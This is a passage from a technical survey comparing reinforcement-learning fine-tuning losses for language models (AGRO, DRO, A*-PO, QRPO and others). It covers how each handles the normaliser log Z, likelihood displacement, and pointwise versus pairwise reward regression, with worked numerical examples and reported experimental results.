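When the responses come from another model, adding an ordinary KL penalty as a separate term isn't enough to ensure that training reaches the best policy. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, using a small tabular problem with all responses drawn from the reference policy. They used the average reward of the other responses as the baseline and added the gradient of the KL divergence, and the policy didn't converge to the best one. This result is relevant to GRPO, which usually has the penalty as a separate term. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that REINFORCE with a group baseline has an off-policy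 interpretation, but that alone doesn't ensure that it converges to the best policy.

Tang and colleagues' alternative, AGRO (any-generation reward optimization), did converge. It minimises the variance of the regularised reward among the responses to each prompt. Variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so AGRO trains on differences in regularised reward. With two responses per prompt, its loss is the same as CoPG's up to a constant. With more, each response's baseline is the average regularised reward of the others.

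A third team reached the same loss from research on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, begin with a regression on absolute reward that contains log Z(x). They estimate log Z(x) as the group average of r(x,y)/β minus the log-ratio. After substitution, the error for each response is

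(log-ratio − group mean log-ratio) − (reward − group mean reward) / β

Both parts are centred, so the absolute regression has become a regression on differences.

The experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters most when the responses are far from what the current policy would produce. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. When every response came from the untrained model, AGRO reached a higher peak accuracy than policy gradient with a KL penalty, and policy gradient without the penalty collapsed. When half the responses were replayed and half were fresh, AGRO and policy gradient with the penalty did not differ significantly.

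Bartoldson and colleagues built a system in which some processors generate responses continuously while another trains on the stored results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.8% more accurate than an asynchronous version of DPO and ran 1.5 times as fast. The system also used more responses per prompt than such methods usually do (20 instead of 4, for example) and favoured high-reward responses, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

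Their test of staleness on TL;DR is more informative. They varied how often training prioritised responses from the latest round of generation. The win rate was 67% when training favoured recent responses 40% of the time, 82% at 50%, and 80% at 60%. Three settings are too few to locate a threshold, but they show that a loss can have the right optimum on any data and still do badly when trained on old data. Tang and colleagues also say that AGRO can become unstable when the data are very far off-policy.

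### Centring only the reward

The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a simpler regression, which Xu and colleagues analyse. It subtracts the group's mean reward and fits the log-ratio of each response directly to the result:

log-ratio = (reward − mean reward) / β

As in REBEL, the log-ratio is relative to the policy that generated the responses. The method subtracts the mean reward in place of β log Z(x), although the two are not equal. A constant added to every reward therefore cancels, and in that sense the method uses reward differences, but the log-ratio on the left side of the equation is absolute rather than a difference between two responses.

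In the running example with β = 1, the targets for A, B and C are 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7, each 0.327 too high. No policy can meet all three, because the probabilities would add to 1.39. The closest fit gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, compared with 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 for the best policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the shortcut amounts to adding a second penalty, a χ² divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more than the KL penalty does. The added penalty may be useful when a group is too small for a reliable target.

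They tested the method on mathematics with 16 updates per batch of responses, so most updates used responses from an earlier version of the model. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The Kimi method's result is from its best setting. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that gives each whole response a clipped importance weight, scaled for length.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 30B |
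|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient on fresh responses | 18.5% | – |
| Kimi's regression | 19.6% | 44.0% |

The regression matched fresh-response training at 4.6 times the speed. Its 1.1-point lead over that method isn't reliable, since one of its three settings scored 17.6%. With the larger model, importance weighting did as well as regression. The stale-data methods in the table all centre the reward within a group, so a lack of reward differences can't explain GRPO's low scores.

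### Stale data without pairs

Le Roux and colleagues keep absolute reward and train on single responses. Their method, TOPR, gives a right answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, with no KL penalty. With these rewards, plain REINFORCE fails on another model's responses because training can improve the off-policy objective without limit by driving the probability of one wrong answer towards zero, and the model eventually breaks down.

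TOPR applies importance weights only to wrong answers. Right answers always have a weight of 1, so the policy quickly learns even those it was unlikely to produce. A wrong answer has a weight of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1, where π is the policy and μ is the model that generated the answer. It therefore drops out of training as the policy stops producing it.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with 16 stored solutions per problem. Plain REINFORCE improved and then collapsed, PPO made little progress because clipping removed most of the data, and DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Ordinary importance sampling performed as well as TOPR in the default setup, so its variance did less harm there than the theory might suggest. But when 60% of the solutions were wrong and the limit on gradient size was 100 instead of 1, importance sampling left the model with 31% unusable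 solutions, up from 12% before training, while TOPR still improved it. Le Roux and colleagues left out CoPG because they considered it similar to DPO and IPO, so there is no direct comparison between CoPG and TOPR.

TOPR does without an estimate of the prompt-only part, which is reasonable when a checker fixes the meaning of +1 and −1. A baseline c, the same for all problems, changes how much right and wrong answers count. If a share p of the stored answers is right, their share of the total weight is

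p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

With the mean reward as the baseline, this share is always 50%. Accuracy was highest when the share was about 10–20%, both for a dataset with 10% correct answers and for one with 50%. In the second dataset, the mean reward is 0, but a share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7. The mean reward was therefore not the best baseline in these experiments. This doesn't contradict CoPG's theorem, which concerns the endpoint of training with a KL penalty, because Le Roux and colleagues measured accuracy after one pass through the data without a penalty.

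Below-average responses also cause problems in GRPO. *BAPO* (2025) reports that as training data get older, clipping removes more tokens, the policy's outputs become less varied and training less stable. But GRPO can train on much older data when these responses are handled better. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) divides training into a few large stages, such as four, each with one round of generation followed by many updates. It loosens the clipping and, in responses with a negative advantage, drops the updates that follow a trigger point. Across five models, this version matched or beat standard GRPO on mathematics in about half the time.

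## Can a policy be fitted to absolute reward in the same way?

REBEL and CoPG remove log Z(x) by subtracting one response's equation from another's. If something else supplies that term, the policy can be fitted to the reward of a single response:

loss = ( r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) )²

Each response then has its own target. In the running example, with β = 1, the log-ratios of summaries A, B and C should be 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. The responses can come from any source, and each prompt needs only one. This suits feedback from chatbot users, such as a thumbs-up on a single reply. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that such feedback is cheaper and far more abundant than comparisons between two replies.

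The term β log Z(x) is also called the optimal value, V*(x), because it is the highest score any policy can reach on the prompt after subtracting the KL penalty. The methods APA, DRO, A*-PO and QRPO obtain this value in different ways, and how accurate it must be depends on where the training responses come from.

### What a wrong value does

If the regression uses 0 instead of the optimal value of 1.027, the targets for A, B and C become 2, 1 and 0. No policy can meet these targets, because the probabilities would add up to 2.79. The fitted policy is a compromise that favours the most frequent responses in the training data.

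| Value used | Source of the summaries | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.027 (correct) | Any that includes all three | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| 0 | Reference policy | 0.36, 0.34, 0.31 |
| 0 | Weaker model that mostly writes C | 0.24, 0.35, 0.41 |
| 0 | Fresh samples from the policy itself | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |

In the last row, the value acts as an ordinary baseline, so an error in it adds noise but doesn't change the policy that training converges to. Richemond and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted policy's distance from the best one is limited by a product of the error in the value and the mismatch between the policy's probabilities and those of the data. If either is zero, the fitted policy is the best one.

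### APA: a value network and no normaliser

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, fit the policy token by token. Their method, APA, trains a separate value network, as PPO does, and uses its predictions to compute an advantage for each token. The loss is

( log(π(a|s) / π_init(a|s)) − Adv(s,a)/λ )²

Here s is the prompt and the tokens so far, a is the next token, π_init is the model before reinforcement learning, and λ corresponds to β. The value network removes the reward that all continuations share. The exact target would also subtract log Z(s), where Z(s) is the normaliser for the next-token distribution, but APA sets Z(s) to 1.

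Zhu and colleagues justify this with an approximation. Z(s) is the average of exp(Adv/λ) over possible next tokens. When Adv/λ is small, the exponential is close to 1 + Adv/λ, and the advantages average about zero, so Z(s) is close to 1.

The error in this approximation is roughly the variance of the advantages divided by 2λ². If each summary in the example were a single token and λ were 1, every target would be 0.327 too high, as in Kimi's regression. With λ = 0.1, the value used in APA's experiments, every target would be 11.4 too high. The approximation is accurate only when token-level advantages are well below λ. At λ = 0.1, advantages with a standard deviation of 0.02 would give an error of only 0.02.

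A better justification is that APA trains on samples from a recent version of the policy. An error shared by all targets at the same point in the text then has little effect on the average update. This doesn't hold for a fixed dataset, where Zhu and colleagues saw APA's performance drop significantly. They attribute the drop to the dataset not covering the text that the new policy generates, but the missing normaliser may also have contributed.

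APA handles prompt-level offsets no better than PPO. If λ is 0.1 and the value network hasn't yet learned an offset of one point, the target for the last token is off by 10.

### DRO: learning the value together with the policy

Richemond and colleagues designed DRO (direct reward optimisation) for fixed datasets of single responses, where a wrong value does lasting harm. They learn the value along with the policy, minimising the same squared error over both the policy and a value network V(x).

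They prove that the best policy and the optimal value are the only solution, provided the data and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. As in an exact REBEL fit, the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so V(x) must equal β log Z(x) if the error is zero on every response.

For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average regularised reward of the responses to x in the data. With this V(x), the loss is half the variance of the regularised reward. DRO with a perfectly trained value network therefore has the same objective as AGRO and CoPG, up to a constant factor, even though each of its training examples contains only one response.

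DRO can train on prompts with one response each because its value network can learn from other prompts, whereas CoPG needs pairs of responses. But a flexible network could set V(x) to the one observed reward for each prompt, which would make the loss zero while the policy still equaled the reference. This is less likely in Richemond and colleagues' experiments, where several responses could share a prompt.

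DRO's win rate over the supervised fine-tuned model was 76.6% with a separate value for each prompt and 72.1% with a single value for each batch. It fell to 55.5% when the policy and the value shared one network.

DRO beat KTO, another method for single responses, in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. DRO learns V(x), while KTO assumes the same normaliser for every prompt in a batch. DRO also trained on numerical rewards, while KTO used only whether each reward was above the batch average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning V(x).

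### A*-PO: estimating the value before training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do without a value network. Their method, A*-PO, samples N responses to each prompt from the reference policy before training starts, scores them and computes

V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) · Σ exp(r(x,y_i)/β) )

Training then samples one new response per prompt and fits β times that response's log-ratio to r(x,y) − V̂(x). The method is meant for mathematical problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brantley and colleagues used N = 8 and β = 0.5 to estimate V̂(x).

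| Right answers among the eight | Estimated value | Target for a right answer | Target for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The policy's first right answer to a hard problem gets the full target of 1. It doesn't need a wrong answer in the same batch for contrast, as it would in GRPO.

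Eight samples can be enough to estimate the optimal value because the reward has a maximum. When β is small, the optimal value is close to 1 + β log p, where p is the reference policy's chance of solving the problem. Misjudging p by a factor of two changes the value by at most 0.69β. The error can be much larger when all eight samples fail, because the estimate is then 0. This happens 66% of the time when p = 0.05. The true value at that p is 0.70 with β = 0.1 and 0.14 with β = 0.5, so a large β keeps the error small. Brantley and colleagues' theory accordingly requires p to have a lower limit above zero on every problem.

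A*-PO uses a much smaller β of 0.001 in the regression itself. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and two of the eight stored answers are right. The log-ratio target for a right answer is then 0.52/0.001, or about 520. Right answers as a group can become at most four times as likely, so their average log-ratio can't exceed 1.39. The regression never gets near its target, so A*-PO behaves like a policy gradient with a baseline computed in advance. Because the samples are fresh, using a value computed for a different β doesn't bias the update. It probably helps, since the optimal value for β = 0.001 would be 0.999, which would give right answers almost no weight.

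The β used for the estimate sets the baseline between the mean of the stored rewards (very large β) and their maximum (very small β). Test accuracy improved as Brantley and colleagues lowered this β from infinity towards 1/8. Accuracy also improved with more stored samples, levelling off at about eight samples. A*-PO roughly matched PPO, GRPO and REBEL on mathematics in less training time.

### Why sampling fails for an unbounded reward

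The same estimate can fail badly with a reward model whose scores have no upper limit. Matrenok and colleagues show this by grouping responses according to their reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, but all texts with the same reward r contribute the same factor, exp(r/β). The sum is therefore an average over the rewards that the reference policy earns:

Z(x) = E[exp(r/β)], with r = r(x,y) and y drawn from π_ref

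Statisticians call this the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β. It depends only on the distribution of a single number.

If the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the estimate of log Z(x) from n samples has a standard error of about

√( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n )

once n is large. For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues conclude that a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples per prompt. Their formula gives e^100, which is closer to 3 × 10^43. The number depends entirely on the ratio of σ to β. It is about 55 when σ is twice β and 8,100 when it is three times β.

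With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the rewards that dominate the average are about ten standard deviations above the mean. The reference policy would produce a response with a reward that high about once in 10^23 attempts. A sample of realistic size contains no such responses, so its estimate is too low. With 1,000 responses, the estimate of β log Z(x) is about 2.6, while the true value is 5. The best policy would also produce almost nothing but these extremely rare responses, so the target is unrealistic too under these assumptions. A real reward model's scores are unlikely to remain Gaussian that far from the mean.

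### QRPO: changing the reward so that Z is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by replacing the reward with one whose distribution they know. Their method, QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization), uses the quantile reward, which is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y:

q(x,y) = Pr( r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref

A response at the median has a quantile reward of 0.5, and one that beats 90% of reference responses has 0.9. If ties are negligible, 10% of the reference policy's responses have a quantile reward below 0.1, 20% have one below 0.2, and so on. The quantile rewards are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original scores looked like. The partition function is then a simple integral:

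Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

This is the same number for all prompts. The loss is

( q(x,y) − β log[β (exp(1/β) − 1)] − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) )²

Before training, QRPO samples between 1 and 20 reference responses to each prompt and stores their scores. The quantile reward of a training response is the share of stored scores that its own score equals or exceeds.

At the start, all log-ratios are zero, so training raises a response's probability only if its quantile reward is above β log Z.

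| β | Threshold β log Z | Share of reference responses above it | Log-ratio target for a median response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | −2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | −45 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | under 1% | −493 |

With β = 0.1, the best possible response has a target of only 2.3, which makes it ten times as likely as under the reference policy. The resulting policy is close to sampling 11 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best.

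Estimating the quantile also introduces noise, but far less. With n stored scores, the standard error is √(q(1−q)/n). For a median response and ten stored scores, this is 0.16, or 1.6 in the log-ratio when β is 0.1. With a single stored score, the estimate is a preference label: 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference response, and 0 otherwise. This label is very noisy but correct on average, which is enough for a squared loss if the policy generalises across many examples. On one of Matrenok and colleagues' two chat datasets, where a stronger model had written the responses, their best models needed only one stored score per prompt.

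The quantile reward does not reflect the size of reward gaps, so QRPO's target policy differs from the best policy for the original reward. If A's reward rose from 2 to 20, its quantile would stay the same. Applying a function f to the quantile can give the rewards a chosen distribution, and Z then equals the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. For instance, the inverse of the normal distribution function makes the rewards Gaussian, with an exact Z of exp(1/(2β²)). The developer still has to choose this distribution, and it is the same for every prompt. When a reward has only a few possible values, as with right and wrong answers, the quantiles are no longer evenly spread, and QRPO has to estimate Z by counting how often each value occurs.

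### Two good responses or two bad ones

Matrenok and colleagues argue that training on absolute targets also works better than training on differences. Suppose a dataset has two responses to a prompt, with quantile rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. Both are much better than what the reference policy usually writes. With β = 0.1, their log-ratio targets are 1.8 and 1.3, so QRPO makes both more likely. A paired regression on the same rewards fits only the difference between the two log-ratios, with a target of 0.5, so it starts by making the first response more likely and the second less likely.

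Two bad responses cause the opposite problem. With quantile rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, the targets are −5.7 and −6.7. QRPO lowers the probability of both responses, while the paired regression starts by raising that of the response with reward 0.2. The paired targets are correct, since the best policy also has a difference of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, but they don't determine how high or low the two values in each pair should be.

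The level can then drift, and the better response can become less likely, as Le Roux and colleagues note for DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their analysis covers a family of losses that depend only on the gap between two log-probabilities, including those of DPO and REBEL. Pal and colleagues, among others, had reported likelihood displacement earlier in 2024.

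They found displacement even with a single prompt and one-token answers. The models had to say whether they agreed with a statement, and DPO trained them to prefer one token to another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and versions of "Yes" became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

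Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to the similarity of the two responses. The subtraction in a paired loss removes from the update whatever the responses' internal representations share. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and once that cancels, the update can favour tokens that are merely unlike "Never". The subtraction that usefully removes an offset from the reward can therefore also remove useful information from the update. Filtering out pairs with very similar representations prevented the drop in refusals, and it worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term.

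These experiments used preference labels. DPO keeps widening the gap between two responses, whereas REBEL stops at a target. A finite target doesn't seem to prevent displacement, though, because IPO, which also fits the gap to a fixed number, gave similar results in the one-token experiments. Displacement under DPO can also persist. In the experiments reported in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the next three.

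### When a fall in probability is correct

A response's probability can fall even when training is working. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that the average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In the running example, the best policy has an average of 0.2 × 0.973 − 0.3 × 0.027 − 0.5 × 1.027 = −0.327. Training moves probability from typical responses to better and rarer ones, so most responses in a sample should become less likely.

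This can include preferred responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before running DPO, which makes those responses typical of the policy's output. On TL;DR, *From r to Q* found that the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO when this fine-tuning came first. Without it, the log-ratios of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

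By QRPO's thresholds, both members of a random pair of reference responses should lose probability in 59% of cases with β = 0.1, and in 91% with β = 0.01. In Matrenok and colleagues' own runs, when the reference policy had written the training data, the responses lost probability on average at every β they tried. When the data came from elsewhere, preferred responses gained probability at β = 0.1, but at 0.01 and below both preferred and rejected responses lost it.

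Absolute targets therefore set how far a response's probability should fall, but not which other responses should gain that probability. In the three-summary example, fixing the probabilities of A and B also fixes C's. In a real dataset, the training responses make up a tiny share of all the text the model could write, so their targets barely restrict the rest. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with β = 0.0003, where the target for a median response is about −1,700, which training can't realistically reach. They say that this setting relies on the model generalising towards better responses, and that performance improved quickly at first but later degraded sharply. QRPO is better protected against drift at β = 0.1, where training can reach its targets.

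### Pairs of fresh samples

The objection to pairs is much weaker when the policy generates new ones throughout training. In the running example, a policy-gradient update on A and B lowers B's logit by 0.5, and an update on B and C raises it by 0.5. The policy samples the first pair with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.30, so the average change is −0.06 + 0.15 = 0.09, which is exactly the ordinary policy gradient for B. The conflict between the updates is noise that averages out over many samples.

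If a fixed dataset contains only A and B for this post, nothing offsets the updates that make B less likely. Sampling new responses during training also corrects drift. If training accidentally makes "Yes" more likely, the policy starts answering "Yes", the reward model gives those answers low scores, and later updates make them less likely again. A fixed dataset may never include "Yes". Paired losses therefore do harm mainly when the data is fixed and has poor coverage.

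It isn't limited to such data, however. Razin and colleagues say their analysis also applies to pairs generated by the model. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of right answers often rose very little under GRPO, and sometimes fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that in GRPO training with search tools, the probability of right answers fell sharply after about step 120, and training then collapsed.

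*ANCORA* (2026) attributes the problem to small samples. If a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, the exact gradient spreads its downward push thinly over all the wrong ones. A gradient estimated from N samples, one of them right, pushes down only the N − 1 wrong answers that the policy happened to write. The policy may learn to avoid those particular texts instead of wrong answers in general.

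This problem comes from lowering the probability of sampled responses, so it can also arise without pairs. A*-PO gives a wrong answer a target of −0.72 when half the stored answers are right, and PPO lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages. The GRPO results therefore weaken the claim that fresh samples are safe, but they are not evidence that absolute reward is safer.

### How absolute are the absolute targets?

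If a reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the quantile rewards don't change, because the stored scores rise by the same amount as the new ones. The optimal value also rises by 5, so r(x,y) − V*(x) stays the same. QRPO and A*-PO are therefore invariant to prompt-level offsets in the same sense as P3O and REBEL. DRO and APA become invariant once their value networks have learned the offset.

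Rearranging A*-PO's target shows why:

r(x,y) − V̂(x) = −β log( (1/N) · Σ exp( (r(x,y_i) − r(x,y)) / β ) )

The right-hand side contains only reward differences between the new response and the stored ones. When β is very large, this side becomes the new response's reward minus the average stored reward, which is the contrastive reward that Shen and colleagues used with PPO. QRPO uses only the sign of each difference to compute its quantile.

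A raw absolute score contains strictly more information than a relative signal, as Matrenok and colleagues say, but QRPO discards the extra information before training. A program that passes 60% of its tests can receive a high or low quantile reward, depending on how many tests the reference policy's programs pass.

The methods differ in what they compare a response with, and in whether that comparison also changes the policy.

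| Method | What a response is compared with | Does the same update also train on the comparison response? |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, CoPG | A second response in the same training example | Yes |
| RLOO | Other fresh responses in the group | Yes |
| A*-PO | Eight stored reference responses | No |
| QRPO | 1 to 20 stored reference responses | No |
| DRO, APA | A value network's prediction | There is no comparison response |

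A*-PO and QRPO compare each new response with responses stored in advance, so two good responses can both gain probability, and each update needs only one new response per prompt. But the stored responses become outdated as the policy improves. Once the policy's responses score higher than nearly all of them, every new response has a quantile reward close to 1, and QRPO no longer distinguishes good responses from excellent ones. A*-PO preserves the size of the gaps in reward, but its baseline becomes too low and adds noise.

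Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference policy with the latest policy from time to time and sampling new comparison responses. If the reward were fixed, each round would build on the previous one in optimizing the same reward, as in REBEL. But the quantile reward is measured against the reference policy, so it changes when that policy is replaced.

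## When is a difference easier to learn than a level?

The methods covered so far take a reward score as given and use it to train a policy. The choice between differences and absolute values also arises earlier, when developers train a scorer on numerical ratings. The scorer can fit the ratings themselves (value regression) or the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt (difference regression).

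Results comparing the two methods are mixed. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which training on pairs worked better than fitting single values for mathematical reasoning and for judging speech quality. In an older study on Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### Offsets against noise

Suppose the rating of a summary y of post x is

rating = b(x) + θ · f(x,y) + noise

Here b(x) is the prompt-level offset, f(x,y) is 1 if the summary states the author's question and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the number of points that stating the question adds to the rating. The noise is independent for each rating and has variance σ². Raters score two summaries of each of 100 posts, and each summary has a 50% chance of stating the question.

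Value regression estimates θ by comparing the average rating of the 100 or so summaries that state the question with the average of the 100 or so that don't. The offsets act as extra noise, so if their variance is τ², the estimate's variance is about (σ² + τ²) · 2/100.

Difference regression learns only from the roughly 50 pairs in which one summary states the question and the other doesn't. The offset cancels in each pair, but the noise of both ratings remains, so each difference has a noise variance of 2σ². The estimate therefore has a variance of about 2σ²/50.

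| Standard deviation of noise | Standard deviation of offsets | Standard error, value regression | Standard error, difference regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Suppose stating the question is really worth half a point. With the large offsets, value regression gets the sign of θ wrong about 13% of the time, while difference regression gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. With the small offsets, value regression is more accurate, though both rarely get the sign wrong.

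With two responses per prompt, the two methods are equally accurate when the offsets vary as much as the noise. More responses per prompt favour differences, because with k rated responses and a regression on all pairs, differencing multiplies the noise variance of the estimate by only k/(k − 1), the same factor as for a sampled baseline. With eight responses, differences give the more accurate estimate once the standard deviation of the offsets exceeds 0.38 times that of the noise.

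This factor arises because fitting all the differences within each prompt gives the same θ as fitting the ratings with a separate free intercept for every prompt. Differencing therefore uses up one rating per prompt, which is half the data when k = 2 and an eighth when k = 8. Only the unpredictable part of the offset matters. If harsh ratings are predictable from the post, value regression can learn to predict them, so τ² shrinks.

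The example leaves out a possible advantage of value regression. If a feature varies mostly between prompts, paired responses rarely differ in it, but value regression can still learn its weight by comparing responses to different prompts. Suppose only 10% of a feature's variance is within prompts and there are no offsets. With two responses per prompt, the value estimate then has one-twentieth the variance of the difference estimate.

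But the example also assumes that the offsets are unrelated to the feature. If they are related, value regression has a bias that more data won't remove.

### How value regression can learn the wrong ranking

Lee and colleagues construct a case where this bias reverses the ranking. It has two equally common prompts and two kinds of response, P and Q. The rewards below are scaled so that the highest allowed is 8.

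| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of P | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reward of Q | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Share of responses that are P | 25% | 75% | 50% |

P is better by one point on each prompt, but it has the lower average because most of the P responses in the data answer the prompt where all rewards are low.

The learner chooses between two scorers, neither of which can tell the prompts apart. The first gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0, which ranks them correctly. The second gives them their average rewards, 2.5 and 4.5. The mean squared error is 18 for the first scorer and 6.75 for the second, so value regression picks the second and always prefers the worse response. Adding the best constant to the first scorer would lower its error only to 9. More prompts make this mistake more likely, however many responses each prompt has. Difference regression picks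 the first scorer if at least one prompt in the data has responses of both kinds.

Value regression would also succeed if the available scorers included one that gives the two prompts different levels. A language model receives the prompt as input, so the better it predicts the offsets, the less the example applies to it.

### The theorems

Lee and colleagues generalise this example in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. Their dataset has N_x prompts with N_a responses each, for a total of N = N_x · N_a responses, all sampled from a fixed policy. They assume that the true reward is a response effect plus a prompt-dependent offset, f*(x,y) + b*(x). The learner chooses from a set of scorers that includes f*, while b* can be any function of the prompt. The noise has mean zero and variance at most σ². Rewards are at most R in absolute value, and scorer outputs are at most F.

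They measure error after subtracting each prompt's average from both the predictions and the rewards, so only errors within a prompt count. For a finite set of scorers, the limits on the mean squared error are as follows, leaving out numerical constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of scorers:

value regression: ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N

difference regression: F²/N_x + (F·R + σ²)/N

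Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any available scorer achieves on the full reward, including the offset. It is 6.75 in the example with P and Q. More data doesn't make this term smaller, and difference regression doesn't have it.

The F·R term also shrinks faster for difference regression. With 800 prompts and 64 responses to each, it is divided by 51,200 instead of 800. This can matter a lot because R includes the offsets and may be far larger than F. Both limits contain F²/N_x, so extra responses to the same prompts can't fully replace new prompts.

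These are upper limits, so a larger one doesn't prove that value regression does worse on a given problem, though the example with P and Q shows that it can.

For linear scorers, which multiply each of d features by a weight, neither method always has the better limit. Training on differences again removes the errors due to offsets, and its main term is then σ²·d_C/N, where d_C is the number of independent feature directions that vary within prompts. If value regression can fit the whole reward, so that ε is zero, its main term is σ²·d_eff/N, where d_eff counts each direction in proportion to the share of its variance that is within prompts. So d_eff is never larger than d_C, which is the advantage of value regression in the 10% case above. Smaller terms can favour either method, depending on how rare the most informative responses or comparisons are.

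A small error leads to good choices only if the data cover the responses the scorer might pick. If the mean squared error is at most γ², picking the top-scoring response loses at most 2γ√(C − 1) in expected reward. C is large if the policy that generated the data rarely writes the responses the scorer might pick.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the scorers miss only an offset. Suppose raters reward brevity for some posts and detail for others, and no available scorer can represent this. The error then differs between responses to the same prompt, so differencing doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues prove that without their assumption, no learning method can avoid a loss of the order of √(C·ε) in the worst case. They leave testing the assumption on language models to future work.

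### Missing comparisons cost more than added noise

A simulation by Lee and colleagues separately varies the size of the offsets and the frequency of useful comparisons. Each dataset has 200 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The reward depends on which of two kinds a response belongs to, and the better kind varies by prompt. For every prompt, the policy that generates the data favours one kind. Offset sizes are relative to a typical response effect of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, where regret is the reward lost by not picking the best response, so positive numbers favour difference regression.

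| Chance of the rarer kind | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.000 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.034 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.000 | +0.000 | +0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

When the rarer kind has a 2% chance, only about 30 of the 200 prompts have responses of both kinds. Even so, value regression leads by only 0.004 without an offset, and it loses that lead once the offset is about a quarter of the response effect. When the chance is 50%, the offsets are unrelated to the features, so they cause no bias and the methods barely differ.

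In the top row, no prompt ever has both kinds of response, so the differences contain no information about which kind is better. Value regression can still learn this by comparing prompts, and it performs much better at every offset size. In this simulation, the noise added by differencing hardly matters, but a complete lack of relevant comparisons greatly hurts performance.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing between the methods automatically. They mixed the two losses in different proportions and kept the mix that best predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. The chosen mix had regret close to that of the better method in every row of the table except the top one, where the problem can't be detected from held-out differences.

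### A test on stored language-model responses

The same paper compares the methods on real responses. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 English prompts from seven datasets, including TL;DR, and had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write 1,000 responses to each prompt. They represented each response by a fixed list of 3,072 numbers, the average of the model's final-layer activations over the response. They got the rewards from three public reward models: ArmoRM and two Skywork models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen3.

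They then trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, using between 2 and 512 scored responses per prompt. For each of the other 200 prompts, the scorer picked one of the 1,000 stored responses. The regret was the reward of the best stored response minus the reward of the response the scorer picked. They repeated this with five random seeds, and both methods used the same prompts and responses each time.

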